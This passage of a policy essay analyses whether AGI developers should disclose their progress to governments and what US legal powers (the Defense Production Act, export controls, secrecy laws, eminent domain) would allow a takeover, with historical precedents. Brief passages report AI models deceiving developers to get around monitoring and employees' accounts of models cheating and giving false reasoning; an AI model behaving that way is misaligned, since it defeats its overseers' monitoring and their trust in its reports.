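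Arms manufacturers have mostly kept their independence by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more tempting targets, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for mass unemployment. He wants American leaders to pledge regularly that they won't nationalize these companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them, and if possible to write these pledges into laws and treaties.

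A promise of this kind can encourage hiding if it covers everybody. In the earlier invented example, hiding is the better choice while the chance of discovery is below 52 per cent. Suppose a pledge to everyone cuts the chance of takeover from 30 to 10 per cent for projects that come forward, and from 60 to 20 per cent for concealed projects that the government discovers. Disclosure becomes more valuable, but hiding becomes much safer, and the threshold rises to 85 per cent. If the pledge covers only companies that come forward, the threshold falls to 28 per cent. To encourage disclosure, a government would therefore have to exclude companies that hide from the pledge.

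Bostrom's model includes other pressures towards disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose more, which he lists as one reason for companies to stay private. He also suggests that an AGI company could meet regularly with a government task force or have officials working inside it. He admits that investors might then need extra reassurance, since a government with that access could more easily take over the work.

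Making the promise believable is much harder. A President could repeat it every year and still abandon it after a frightening demonstration. Some of Bostrom's safeguards are meant to work even then. A company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, out of the American government's reach. It could also build its American data centres to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending them coded messages. No single country could then stop the project, but a large group could.

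These safeguards could easily cause the takeover they are meant to prevent. Officials who thought AGI was decisive would be very unlikely to let a company send the weights overseas or give foreign governments an off switch, and might seize the project to prevent either. Wide share ownership looks more practical. If senators, pension funds and allied governments had money in the company, many influential people would lose money if the government confiscated it. That would probably protect the company better against a politician who wanted its profits than against a President who saw AGI as a weapon.

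### Welcoming the state

For people who want the government to take charge, the risk of seizure is a reason to disclose. Aschenbrenner wants officials to see AGI coming early enough to prepare their own project, and Ackerman would confiscate the companies whether or not they had built AGI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a project run by a group of democracies. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding countries. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would ban frontier training anywhere else. This would be a seizure for any company that objected, because it would keep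 its shareholders but lose control of its most important work.

The attraction is that a project without close competitors could slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and no single country would control superintelligence. Forethought also lists drawbacks, including bureaucracy and the concentration of so much power in one organisation. It thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if their leaders believe that AI could soon start improving itself very quickly, and suggests making those leaders more aware of the possibility. Convincing evidence from a developer would be one of the best ways to do that.

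However, the developer can't control how officials use the evidence. An American President who came to believe in an intelligence explosion might well prefer a national project to one that gave Germany and Japan a say. Bostrom objects that a national project would deny ownership and influence to the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States, and that it might not stay under democratic control even within the country.

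Supporters of state control also need officials to know what the system can do, but they have good reason to keep its methods and weights closed, because a government can't take charge of something that everyone already has. Timing matters too. Forethought wants people to work out a detailed design now, in case political opinion changes suddenly. If a developer announced AGI before the design was ready, the government would probably choose whatever it could set up fastest, which is more likely to be a national project than an international one.

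## How visible an AGI project is to governments

In the invented example about hiding, concealment was worthwhile as long as the chance of the government finding out was below 52 per cent. In practice, that chance depends on what the developer is trying to hide, because a government will almost certainly notice a large AI project but could easily fail to learn what its newest system can do.

### Buildings, chips and contracts

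The largest AI data centres can use as much electricity as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in operation in November 2026. It can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

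Epoch AI is a research group that can't force anyone to give it information, so it works from satellite images, building permits, news reports and company announcements. It often estimates a site's power from visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Within that margin, New Carlisle could have between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A government that has its own satellites and can ask the power company should be able to make better estimates.

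Officials also get plenty of warning before the biggest sites open, because these take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a company could spread its work over several of them.

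Governments can also look for AGI projects through chip sales, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier developers use and a government can ask it who is buying. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, who may not be the final user. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, which faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Intelligence agencies evidently watch the chip trade, but the allegations came after Megaspeed had become a large customer.

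Developers that rent computing power also leave contracts and bills with their suppliers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so officials could ask SpaceXAI about Anthropic. Job advertisements and resignations are weaker evidence because they show what kind of people a company wants or is losing, but seldom what those people have achieved.

### What a building doesn't reveal

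The size of a data centre limits what a company can train there, but it is poor evidence of what the company has trained. California and New York apply their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In June 2025 the largest site had the capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, the whole site would reach 10^26 in about ten days. A tenth of the site would take a little over three months, while the rest served customers. Satellite images can't show how a site divides its chips between training and serving customers, and Epoch AI warns that its figures measure the power a site could draw rather than the power it is drawing.

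Chips serving customers look the same as chips running AI systems that do research. A company could move half of its computing power from customers to its own research without changing anything visible from above.

Outsiders have usually learned about the gap between a company's internal systems and its products afterwards, from the company or its staff. Stix and colleagues collected the few public examples they could find in 2025:

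- OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.
- It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024.
- An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Anyone who followed the industry in 2022 knew that both companies were training large models, but couldn't tell from that how good the models were.

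The gap could become much longer. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, plans only one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that any systems it builds before then, possibly including AGI, will very likely stay inside the company.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a model is used only internally, outside users, academics and journalists can't gather the evidence about it that they would gather about a product. They also note that internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than those customers use, so public tests of a product may understate what the internal version can do.

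Companies describe unreleased systems when it suits them, as Anthropic did with Mythos and with the encryption attack its models found. Dario Amodei has also said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code and that Claude actively helps design the next Claude. An official would learn more about Anthropic's progress from these statements than from any satellite image.

But Anthropic chose what to describe and when, and outsiders can't check most of it. Mathematics is a partial exception, because anybody with the training can check a proof that an unreleased model produced. A proof of a famous open problem is strong evidence of ability even if no outsider has used the model, but it doesn't show how much the mathematicians helped or whether the same system can run a research programme.

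### Staff and spies

Employees are the best source on capabilities. In November 2026, insiders rather than official reports revealed how far OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of their released ones. No law had required either company to disclose the gap.

Officials might not believe a leak. AI companies and their admirers have made so many excited claims that officials could easily dismiss an employee who wrote online that the intelligence explosion had begun. Internal documents, or examples of research the system had done by itself, would be harder to ignore.

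Foreign governments can steal such documents. US law limits how far American intelligence agencies may spy on American companies, but it doesn't stop Chinese agencies from doing so. The US government therefore depends more than the Chinese government does on the company, or someone inside it, choosing to disclose information.

### What developers have to report

Several laws now require developers to tell governments something about models that they have not released.

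| Law | Who receives the information | What it covers | Does it reach models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Yes, but only in summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same kind of summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who the developer and its owners are | Yes, if the model is developed or operating at least partly in New York |
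| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | EU regulators | A general safety framework; serious incidents; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | Probably, though nobody has tested it, and the detailed report may never be due |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | The state Attorney General, federal authorities or the employee's superiors | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Yes |

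SB 53's duty to report on internal use applies to developers with revenues above $500 million a year. The law's text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

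These summaries are about danger, so they may not reveal whether AGI is feasible. A company could honestly report that its newest system poses little catastrophic risk without mentioning that the system does the work of its research staff. Officials considering a takeover would want to know what the system can do at least as much as how dangerous it is.

The incident rules cover more of what happens inside the company. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The cheating and false reasoning that employees described in November 2026 would qualify only if they materially increased that risk, and the company is the first to judge whether they did.

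In California, a developer that conceals an incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither sum would matter much to a company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, though it might care about the scandal.

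It is also unclear how much of this information would reach Washington. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government, but it has no similar provision for the summaries on internal use, which the state must restrict to staff who need to see them. New York's office may pass both kinds of report to other government bodies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so California might learn less than before if a developer briefed the President and then signed a classified contract.

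How much the EU can see of an AGI project depends on how regulators read the AI Act. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, and that the exemption for scientific research shouldn't apply to a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. The Act less clearly covers a system used only in California. Even where the Act applies, a developer must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. Under the Act's recitals, building a model into a working internal system counts as placing it on the market, but until regulators enforce that reading, they may see only the company's general safety framework and its reports of serious incidents.

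Kwon and Casper find other weaknesses. California and New York both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The developer also decides which changes are large enough to report. A system assessed in January might be given new training and tools every day in February and be much more capable by March, even if no single change seemed important. If automation made AI progress four times as fast, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would go unreported during the three months between reports.

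They also worry that regulators can't demand information from companies they don't know about, a problem New York's disclosure statement is meant to solve. The statement hardly matters for the leading developers, whose names are well known and whose data centres are easy to see. It identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models, which officials would find hardest to learn about elsewhere.

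Nobody has to verify the reports. Felix Moses, an AI safety advocate, notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that California has created a voluntary scheme for independent auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies for proposals on compulsory verification and auditors based inside the companies. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but these are not yet law.

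SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. These rules do not protect an engineer who reveals that AGI is close only because they think the country should know, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

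Federal law imposes no general duty of this kind. The federal testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and covers models that a company is about to release. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants stronger state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

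### If AI does most of the research

Automating the research would remove most of the evidence that comes from people. Suppose 500 people know about a secret system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking each month. The chance that at least one has talked after six months is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^180, or about 16 per cent. If the system could be discovered no other way, this would take the developer in the example about hiding from well above the 52 per cent threshold to well below it.

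These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each of the 30 people had a 1 per cent chance of talking each month, the chance of the secret coming out within six months would be 84 per cent. Real employees also influence one another, and a single frightening incident could make several of them talk at once. But a company would presumably choose its 30 people partly for their loyalty, which would make a leak less likely.

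With fewer employees, the whistleblower rules would also protect fewer people. The company would have the same reporting duties, but fewer people could tell whether its summaries were honest.

A company's data centres would still be visible if it automated its research. Replacing researchers with AI would require more computing power, most of it before the automated research began. Officials might notice that the company had far more chips than its customers seemed to need, but to be sure, they would have to know how efficiently its models run. Large layoffs would also be ambiguous evidence of automation, because companies cut staff for many reasons.

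A company's public products might eventually reveal an AGI project. If internal progress sped up and the company kept releasing models at its usual rate, each release would be a bigger improvement on the last. Officials could infer that something had changed inside the company, but only after a release, by which time the internal system would have advanced further. If the company stopped releasing its best models, officials would not have even this evidence.

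## What powers the US government has to take over an AI project

No US law provides for seizing an AI company, so a president would have to ask Congress to pass one or rely on statutes written for wars, sanctions, patents and atomic bombs. These statutes give the president considerable power over what a company sells, exports and publishes, but little power to take ownership of it.

### The Defense Production Act

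The Defense Production Act (DPA) used to contain the power that a takeover would need. Title II of the original 1950 law allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The remaining titles cover government orders, subsidies and general matters such as information.

Title I lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fulfil it before its other work. The Pentagon does this routinely for weapons parts. The best-known uses came during Covid, when the government ordered ventilators from General Motors and gave vaccine contracts priority. The company gets paid and its ownership doesn't change, but wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

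A priority order could require a developer to run its newest model for the military before serving anyone else. It is less clear whether an order could make the company build something it doesn't sell, such as a version without safeguards. That question became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. An AGI that a company had kept for its own research would qualify, but the protection is weak because the department can still direct the company to accept the order.

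Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government divided steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers, and in April 2020 it used the power to keep masks and gloves in the country. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the main condition is that the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute applies this test to controls on a material's general civilian distribution, so an ordinary priority order does not have to pass it.

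Officials can also use the DPA to demand information, as President Biden did in his 2023 reporting order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order never required companies to run specific tests or report particular capabilities. In a new demand, officials could ask directly what a company's internal systems can do, a question the state laws on catastrophic risk mostly leave out.

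Courts are unlikely to rule that AGI is unrelated to national defence. In April 2026 Trump declared natural gas storage essential to national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the Act a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025), Congress itself has broadened the Act's definition of national defence.

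But most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended them for a few months at a time. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), runs to 11 December 2026. On 3 December, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing for another stopgap spending law, lasting until 31 March. That law could also extend the DPA, as the last one did. If the DPA isn't extended, a president who learned about AGI after 11 December couldn't use it to issue priority orders.

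The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the DPA to September 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies himself, so this would constrain him less than it appears to. The bill would also let him control the general civilian distribution of a material for only one year, plus up to 180 days if he reports to Congress that national defence requires it.

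### Could the DPA confine frontier training to the state?

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act might achieve much of the effect of nationalization while leaving companies private. The president would declare a government AGI project necessary for national defence, require companies to accept contracts to support it, and allocate the necessary computing power to it. If the project used nearly all of the largest clusters, nobody else could train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their shareholders and existing products but lack the computing power to train successors.

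She thinks the law, read literally, appears to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. I think the doubts are serious. The allocation power exists to supply national defence, so it covers the chips that the state project needs. If the project could use only a third of the chips, the government would struggle to explain why national defence required the rest to go unused. It would in effect be banning private competition, which the DPA doesn't mention.

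The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read enormous powers into generally worded laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorization from Congress for regulatory decisions of great economic and political importance. Closing a whole industry's research would surely be such a decision, although judges might defer more to a president who claimed a military emergency. The president also can't allocate data centres in other countries, so a company with enough chips abroad could continue there unless export controls stopped it from moving its models and expertise.

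### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze property and forbid transactions. The threat must come largely from abroad, and a foreign party must have an interest in the property. Jimmy Carter used the act in November 1979 to freeze about $12 billion of Iranian assets after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and presidents have used it for sanctions since.

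The president could use this act against an American developer mainly to cut the company off from foreign investors, customers and data centres. Freezing property doesn't transfer ownership, and the act permits confiscation only of certain foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. The Supreme Court limited the act further in February 2026, ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it doesn't authorize tariffs.

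Export controls are easier to use because they require no emergency. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export chips, software or technical knowledge. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as it did in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China. Companies have few grounds to challenge such a decision in court.

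These controls also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen who isn't a permanent resident counts as an export. A strict rule on model weights could therefore bar some of a lab's researchers from their work. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a licensing rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

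Export controls mostly don't apply to technology that a company has already published, and they don't let the government run a project. They are most useful as a threat. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad might give officials a veto over its releases in exchange for an export licence, which would give the government some control over the project without seizing it.

### Laws that compel secrecy

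The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application. If they object to its publication, the Patent Office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which lasts a year and which officials can renew indefinitely. An inventor who breaks the order risks two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes them.

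The government had 6,057 of these orders in force at the end of September 2022. Most concern government-funded work, but some cover private inventions, including devices for encrypting messages in the late 1970s. The number of orders is a poor measure of the government's power over AI, because an order applies to an invention in a patent application, and a company can protect a training method as a trade secret instead. A developer that wants to publish its results can also avoid the act by not applying for a patent.

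The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, goes much further. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Other publications then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

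The act doesn't cover AI in general. It would probably cover an unpublished weapon design that an AI worked out, which would give officials a reason to intervene in the lab. To make AGI research itself born secret, Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, and that law would face free speech objections that the *Progressive* case left unresolved.

Under ordinary classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's discovery doesn't become classified just because it is alarming. But work done under a classified contract or joint project can be. A developer that confides in the White House therefore needs to be careful about what it signs, because if it accepts classified work as part of the arrangement, it may lose the right to tell the public about some of its own results.

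### Eminent domain

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, usually the market price. Governments mostly use this power, called eminent domain, to acquire land. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment, so a government that wanted AGI for national defence could easily show a public use.

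The power to take property extends beyond land. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court treated trade secrets as property that the government may have to pay for, and an AI model's weights and training methods would presumably count as trade secrets. The president would still need Congress to authorize the taking and fund it. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI offered in July 2026 implied a price of about $850 billion for the whole company, close to a year of US defence spending.

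A convincing demonstration of AGI would probably raise that price before the government acted. Government lawyers could try to exclude part of the increase by citing *United States v. Cors* (1949), in which the Court refused to compensate a tugboat owner for the rise in value caused by the military's wartime demand. That argument would apply only to an increase caused by the government's demand for AGI, and private customers would want it too.

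The owners usually can't stop an authorized taking on the grounds that they haven't been paid yet. They have to sue for compensation afterwards, so having to pay them makes a takeover expensive but doesn't necessarily delay it.

### What the steel seizure established

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor cancelled it, and the companies sued.

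The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supported Truman's order. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The DPA's requisition power was still in force in 1952, but the government hadn't used it and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The dissenters thought a president could act in an emergency to keep defence production going until Congress decided what to do.

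Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions according to what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
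- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here.

The president would be in the strongest position to seize an AI company if Congress passed a law authorizing it. The owners could still demand compensation and raise constitutional objections, but a court would be unlikely to stop the takeover altogether. Congress can also single out a company. A 2024 law named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and required that TikTok be sold or banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, but it relied heavily on TikTok's links to China, so a law aimed at a wholly American company would be harder to defend in court.

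If Congress didn't pass a new law, government lawyers would look for authority in existing ones. A provision of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain military orders. Those orders must be for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, which doesn't describe a model that millions of people use. The Communications Act lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. The president could argue that these include data centres, but the argument would be weak, and it would more plausibly give him control of the buildings than of the company.

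If those arguments failed, the president would argue that he was in the zone of twilight because Congress had never considered AGI. The owners would reply that Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and deliberately let it expire, much as it had rejected plant seizures before 1952. The owners would have the better argument, and it would be stronger if Congress had refused to pass a seizure bill. A president who acts alone is therefore likely to lose in court if the case gets that far. He might do better to ask Congress to act before a frightening demonstration than to defend his own actions afterward.

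Eight weeks passed between Truman's order to seize the steel mills and the Supreme Court's decision against him. A lower court had ruled against him after three weeks, but the government kept the mills while it appealed. He then returned them in much the same condition. A government that held an AI lab for eight weeks could copy the weights, study the training methods and use the system for its own research. Judges could order it to return the data centre and delete the copies, but they would struggle to confirm that it had done so. They would also have to rely on a president who controlled AGI to obey them, as Truman did.

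### What the government would actually get

Even a lawful seizure would leave the government without some of what makes a frontier developer valuable.

| What the developer has | Could the government take it? | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data | Yes, with legal authority and compensation | Making them work may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down |
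| Its own data centres in the United States | Yes, on the same terms | They need electricity, repairs and expert operators |
| Rented computing power | Yes, but it may need to act against the landlord too | The landlord has other customers and its own right to compensation |
| Data centres abroad | Only with the host country's help | The host may want the system for itself |
| Employees | No | They can resign |
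| Future private investment | No | Investors may fear another seizure |

The government could use the DPA's priority power to order OpenAI to provide a service, but not to make a particular researcher come to work, because that power explicitly excludes employment contracts. The Thirteenth Amendment also forbids involuntary servitude. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used the amendment to strike down a state law that effectively punished workers for leaving a job after taking an advance on their wages.

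Congress could conceivably draft machine-learning researchers. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, and from 1950 the United States had a special draft for doctors. But a reluctant researcher could withhold good ideas, and a manager can't easily tell that from having none. The government would have more success stopping researchers from helping a competitor, through secrecy agreements and export controls. In October 2022, for example, it restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

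Tighter security would itself remove some staff. The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and the leading labs employ many noncitizens. Officials would have to grant exceptions, accept weaker security or exclude foreign researchers who were willing to stay.

These losses matter much less to a government that wants to shut a system down or use one that already exists. A few engineers can keep a finished model running for some time, but a government that wants the next system has to keep the research going. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seized lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, but resignations and new rules halve its speed. If the rival progresses at the lab's former speed, it catches up after a year, or after seven and a half months if the lab slows to a fifth of that speed.

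The government could slow the rival too, by taking its computing power or merging it with the seized lab, but this would spread the same staffing problem across the industry and wouldn't slow developers in China. Congress would also have to replace the private money that pays for new data centres, since few investors would fund one they expected the government to take.

If an AI could do the research, losing staff would matter less, but the government would still need people who could judge whether the AI's work was sound, and the best candidates would be the researchers who built it. Until an AI can replace them, a government that wants both the present system and the next one would do better to contract for a copy of the weights and first use of new models than to take over the project. Under such a contract, the researchers would have less reason to leave, and private investors would keep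 paying for most of the work.

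## What states did when earlier technologies were shown to be feasible

Officials have to choose which of their legal powers to use. The US government faced similar choices over nuclear fission, laser fusion, cryptography and radio. In each case, someone showed that a powerful technology worked or soon would, and the government had to decide how much of it to control.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

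Scientists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and the news spread around the world within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to know whether the split released more neutrons. If it did, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) mentions that he had patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. He had offered the patent first to the British War Office, which saw no need to keep it secret, and then to the Admiralty, which agreed to keep it secret.

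On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading nuclear physicist in France. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* asking that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. A month later, two groups at Columbia University and Joliot-Curie's group in Paris all found that uranium emitted about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history. Enrico Fermi, who led one of the Columbia groups, wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not.

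Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that leading American and British physicists agreed not to publish. Joliot-Curie refused to join them, apparently because one letter had gone to an American journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication then continued freely for about a year, although a few physicists withheld papers. The plan needed everyone to take part, and anyone who kept to it risked losing credit for a discovery to someone who didn't.

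The Americans withheld one result that may have set the German project back badly. A reactor of the kind Fermi planned needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 the Columbia group found that very pure graphite would do, and a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded Fermi not to publish the figure. German physicists tested less pure graphite, decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies could attack. Nobody could have hidden the discovery of fission by 1939, but withholding this one measurement required little sacrifice.

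In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication, and American physicists finally agreed to print nothing that might help Germany. But that June an American journal still published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, the fuel later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

Szilard had expected government money to follow quickly once he had found the neutrons. Fermi briefed the Navy in March 1939 and got a polite hearing. That summer Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and appointed a committee, which granted $6,000 for graphite and other materials.

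The government took nearly three more years to commit. In the summer of 1941 a British committee calculated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October, and the Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction that December. So officials launched the project before anyone had demonstrated the basic process, because an allied government vouched for the physics and they were fighting a war. This makes the bomb a weaker precedent for the claim that demonstrating a technology leads a government to take it over, but it suggests that officials might not wait for a demonstration in a bad enough emergency.

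Physicists had been asking for government money since 1939, and universities and industrial firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work under contract. The government demanded secrecy from the scientists, along with their patents. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who explained in August 1945 that everyone on the project had to assign their inventions in the field to the government.

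Szilard had done more than anyone to alert Washington, but he had little influence over the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, tried to have him interned as an enemy alien and pressed him to sell his patent rights. His case suggests that a developer may not gain a lasting say by briefing officials first.

State control peaked after the war. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel and didn't let private companies into the business until 1954. The senators who drafted the 1946 law conceded that secrecy gave only temporary protection, since other countries' scientists could discover the same facts themselves.

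Secrecy hid the wartime project from most Americans. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, barely twenty officials had formal access to information from all parts of it. Congress funded it through vaguely labelled military spending, and the War Department told only a few congressional leaders, in 1944, what the money was for.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had missed a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium because the referee thought foreign scientists had no interest in it. Early in 1942 Flyorov searched the American and British journals and found nothing on nuclear fission. Fermi, Szilard, Teller and other well-known physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made their nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb without delay. In October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead the Soviet project.

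Stalin had evidence besides Flyorov's letter, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow the British committee's findings. But Flyorov's reasoning was sound, and he needed only a library to do it. The American project would have been harder to detect if dull papers had kept appearing under the same names. Rivals who follow a field closely will notice when publication suddenly stops, so a developer that stops publishing its results gives them a clue.

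### A private attempt at laser fusion

KMS Industries, a research company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, resembled an AGI developer more closely than the Manhattan Project did, because it was privately owned and funded and worked on a technology that officials considered dangerous. It wanted to generate power by using lasers to compress tiny pellets of hydrogen until the nuclei fused. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then controlled American nuclear work, objected that a hydrogen bomb also works by compressing hydrogen until it fuses.

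The AEC was not sure how much power the "born secret" rule gave it over such a company. It had been trying to write a regulation on this since 1964, after private firms began research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. According to a historical study printed by the House Committee, a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress would have granted such a drastic power without mentioning it. The New York City Bar Association thought the draft violated free speech. The commissioners referred the question to outside lawyers in January 1969 and never issued the regulation.

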